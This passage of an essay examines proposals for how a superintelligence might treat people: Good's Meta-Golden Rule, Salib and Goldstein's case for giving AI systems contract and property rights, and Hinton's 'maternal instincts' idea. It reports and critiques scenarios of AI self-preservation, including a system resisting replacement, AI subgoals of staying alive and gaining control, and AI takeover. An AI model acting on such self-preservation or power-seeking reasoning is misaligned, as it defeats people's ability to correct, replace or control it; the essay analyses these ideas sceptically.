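Even then, its curiosity might not be good for the people it studied. In June 1844 hunters landed on an Icelandic island and killed the last known breeding pair of great auks because a dealer wanted specimens. The birds' rarity had made them more valuable to collectors. A curious superintelligence might decide it needed only a few people, or lose interest once it had learned what it wanted to know. People could benefit from its interest without understanding it, but they couldn't take care to stay interesting if they didn't know what made them so.

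### The Meta-Golden Rule

I. J. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile. He also proposed a Meta-Golden Rule, which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge finds the rule wonderful and paradoxical, but says most of his friends don't believe it because it is hard to say what the strong would gain by following it.

A stronger party might spare a weaker one as insurance. A superintelligence couldn't be sure of remaining the strongest mind. It might build a successor that it couldn't control, or meet something older from another star. If it expected such a power to treat it as it had treated people, it would have a reason to spare them. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so leaving that sunlight to people would be worthwhile if it improved the machine's chance of keeping the rest by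 more than that fraction.

Chances this small could count for or against sparing people. A stronger power might despise mercy, or care only about how efficiently the machine had used the Sun. Unless the machine had some reason to think kindness was the safer choice, it would have no reason to spare people as a precaution. The stronger power would also have to find out how the machine had treated people. A machine that had discovered a moral duty to spare the weak wouldn't need any of this reasoning, but that hope has its own difficulties.

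Vinge suggests that if people could follow I. J. Good's rule, which is to treat inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them, this might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is. Their record isn't encouraging, since many people have believed that a far greater being would judge them by their mercy, yet few showed much mercy to animals such as hens. Still, the rule would protect the weak even if they had never heard of it.

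### Rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, want to use the law to make peace more beneficial than war. They consider AI systems that can think strategically, have at least moderate power in the real world, and have goals that differ from people's. Under present law, the company that built such a system would own it. If the system's goals overlapped with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 per cent. The system would have a strong reason to resist being replaced, and people would then have a stronger reason to shut it down.

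They argue that this would probably trap both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Ordinary trade has the same problem when nobody can enforce a deal. In their example, the buyer's payoff comes first and the seller's second:

| | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
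| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by keeping her money and 3 by paying. If the seller doesn't deliver, she gets 1 by keeping her money and nothing by paying. She does better by not paying in either case, so she doesn't pay. The seller reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1. Under an enforceable contract, the injured party can sue, so if only one of them cheats, both get 2. Each then does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does, and both get 3.

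A contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because if an AI overthrew humanity, no working court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of these small bargains to create so much wealth over time that neither side would want to end them by attacking. The threat of a fine might also deter an AI that owned property.

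They think this would work better than a right not to be switched off. Such a right benefits AI systems only by making people worse off, so people would be tempted to withdraw it. People would be most tempted if they expected the systems to become more powerful later, because they would want to strike while they could still win.

The proposal assumes that attacking wins only a share of what exists today, while trade keeps creating new wealth. But land and energy also keep producing. In the widget example, an AI that seized the woman's land would gain 50 widgets an hour for as long as it kept the land, while trade would gain it only 4. Salib and Goldstein answer similar worries by arguing that human work may stay valuable for longer than many people expect, because AI labour could be too valuable to use on lesser tasks. This is less convincing because AI systems can copy themselves, which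 could make their labour less scarce.

AI systems might need property law to deal with one another, and so hesitate to set a precedent by robbing humans. But settlers in North America kept careful deeds among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

People could make many of these bargains without understanding the AI. They can test a vaccine without knowing how the AI designed it, and sell it computing power without knowing what it is for. But they then couldn't tell whether the AI was using the computing power to prepare for a time when it no longer had to buy any. To deter the AI, a court would have to recognise when it had broken a rule and find a penalty it cared about.

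### An AI mother

In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI models "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton said people should stop trying to dominate AI and take the role of a baby with an AI mother. He expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, so he looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The only example he could find was a baby controlling its mother. According to Entrepreneur, he didn't know how to build such an instinct but thought it vital for researchers to try.

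A baby understands almost nothing, but when it cries, somebody gets up to care for it. Hinton said that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die", according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*. A paperclip machine would protect its goal in the same way. If developers could instil the right instinct once, the AI might help to preserve it.

But natural selection gave mothers their instincts by favouring those whose children survived, and nothing similar would happen to an AI unless its developers arranged it. Parental instincts can also fix on the wrong object. A reed warbler feeds whatever begs in its nest, even a cuckoo chick that has pushed out the warbler's eggs and grown to several times the warbler's size. An AI that had learned to respond to signs of human need might similarly come to prefer something that showed those signs more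 strongly than people do.

The care would also have to extend to everyone. In Harris's story about the virus, the owners kill their dogs because they love their children. An AI mother devoted to one country or one company's customers could be just as dangerous to everybody else.

Hinton has since developed the idea, and TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but can't fire their mother. He means this as a recommendation, but it also shows how much control people would give up. A baby can wake its mother at night but has no say in where the family lives. Most children grow up and make such decisions for themselves, but people might never catch up with an AI mother that kept becoming more capable.
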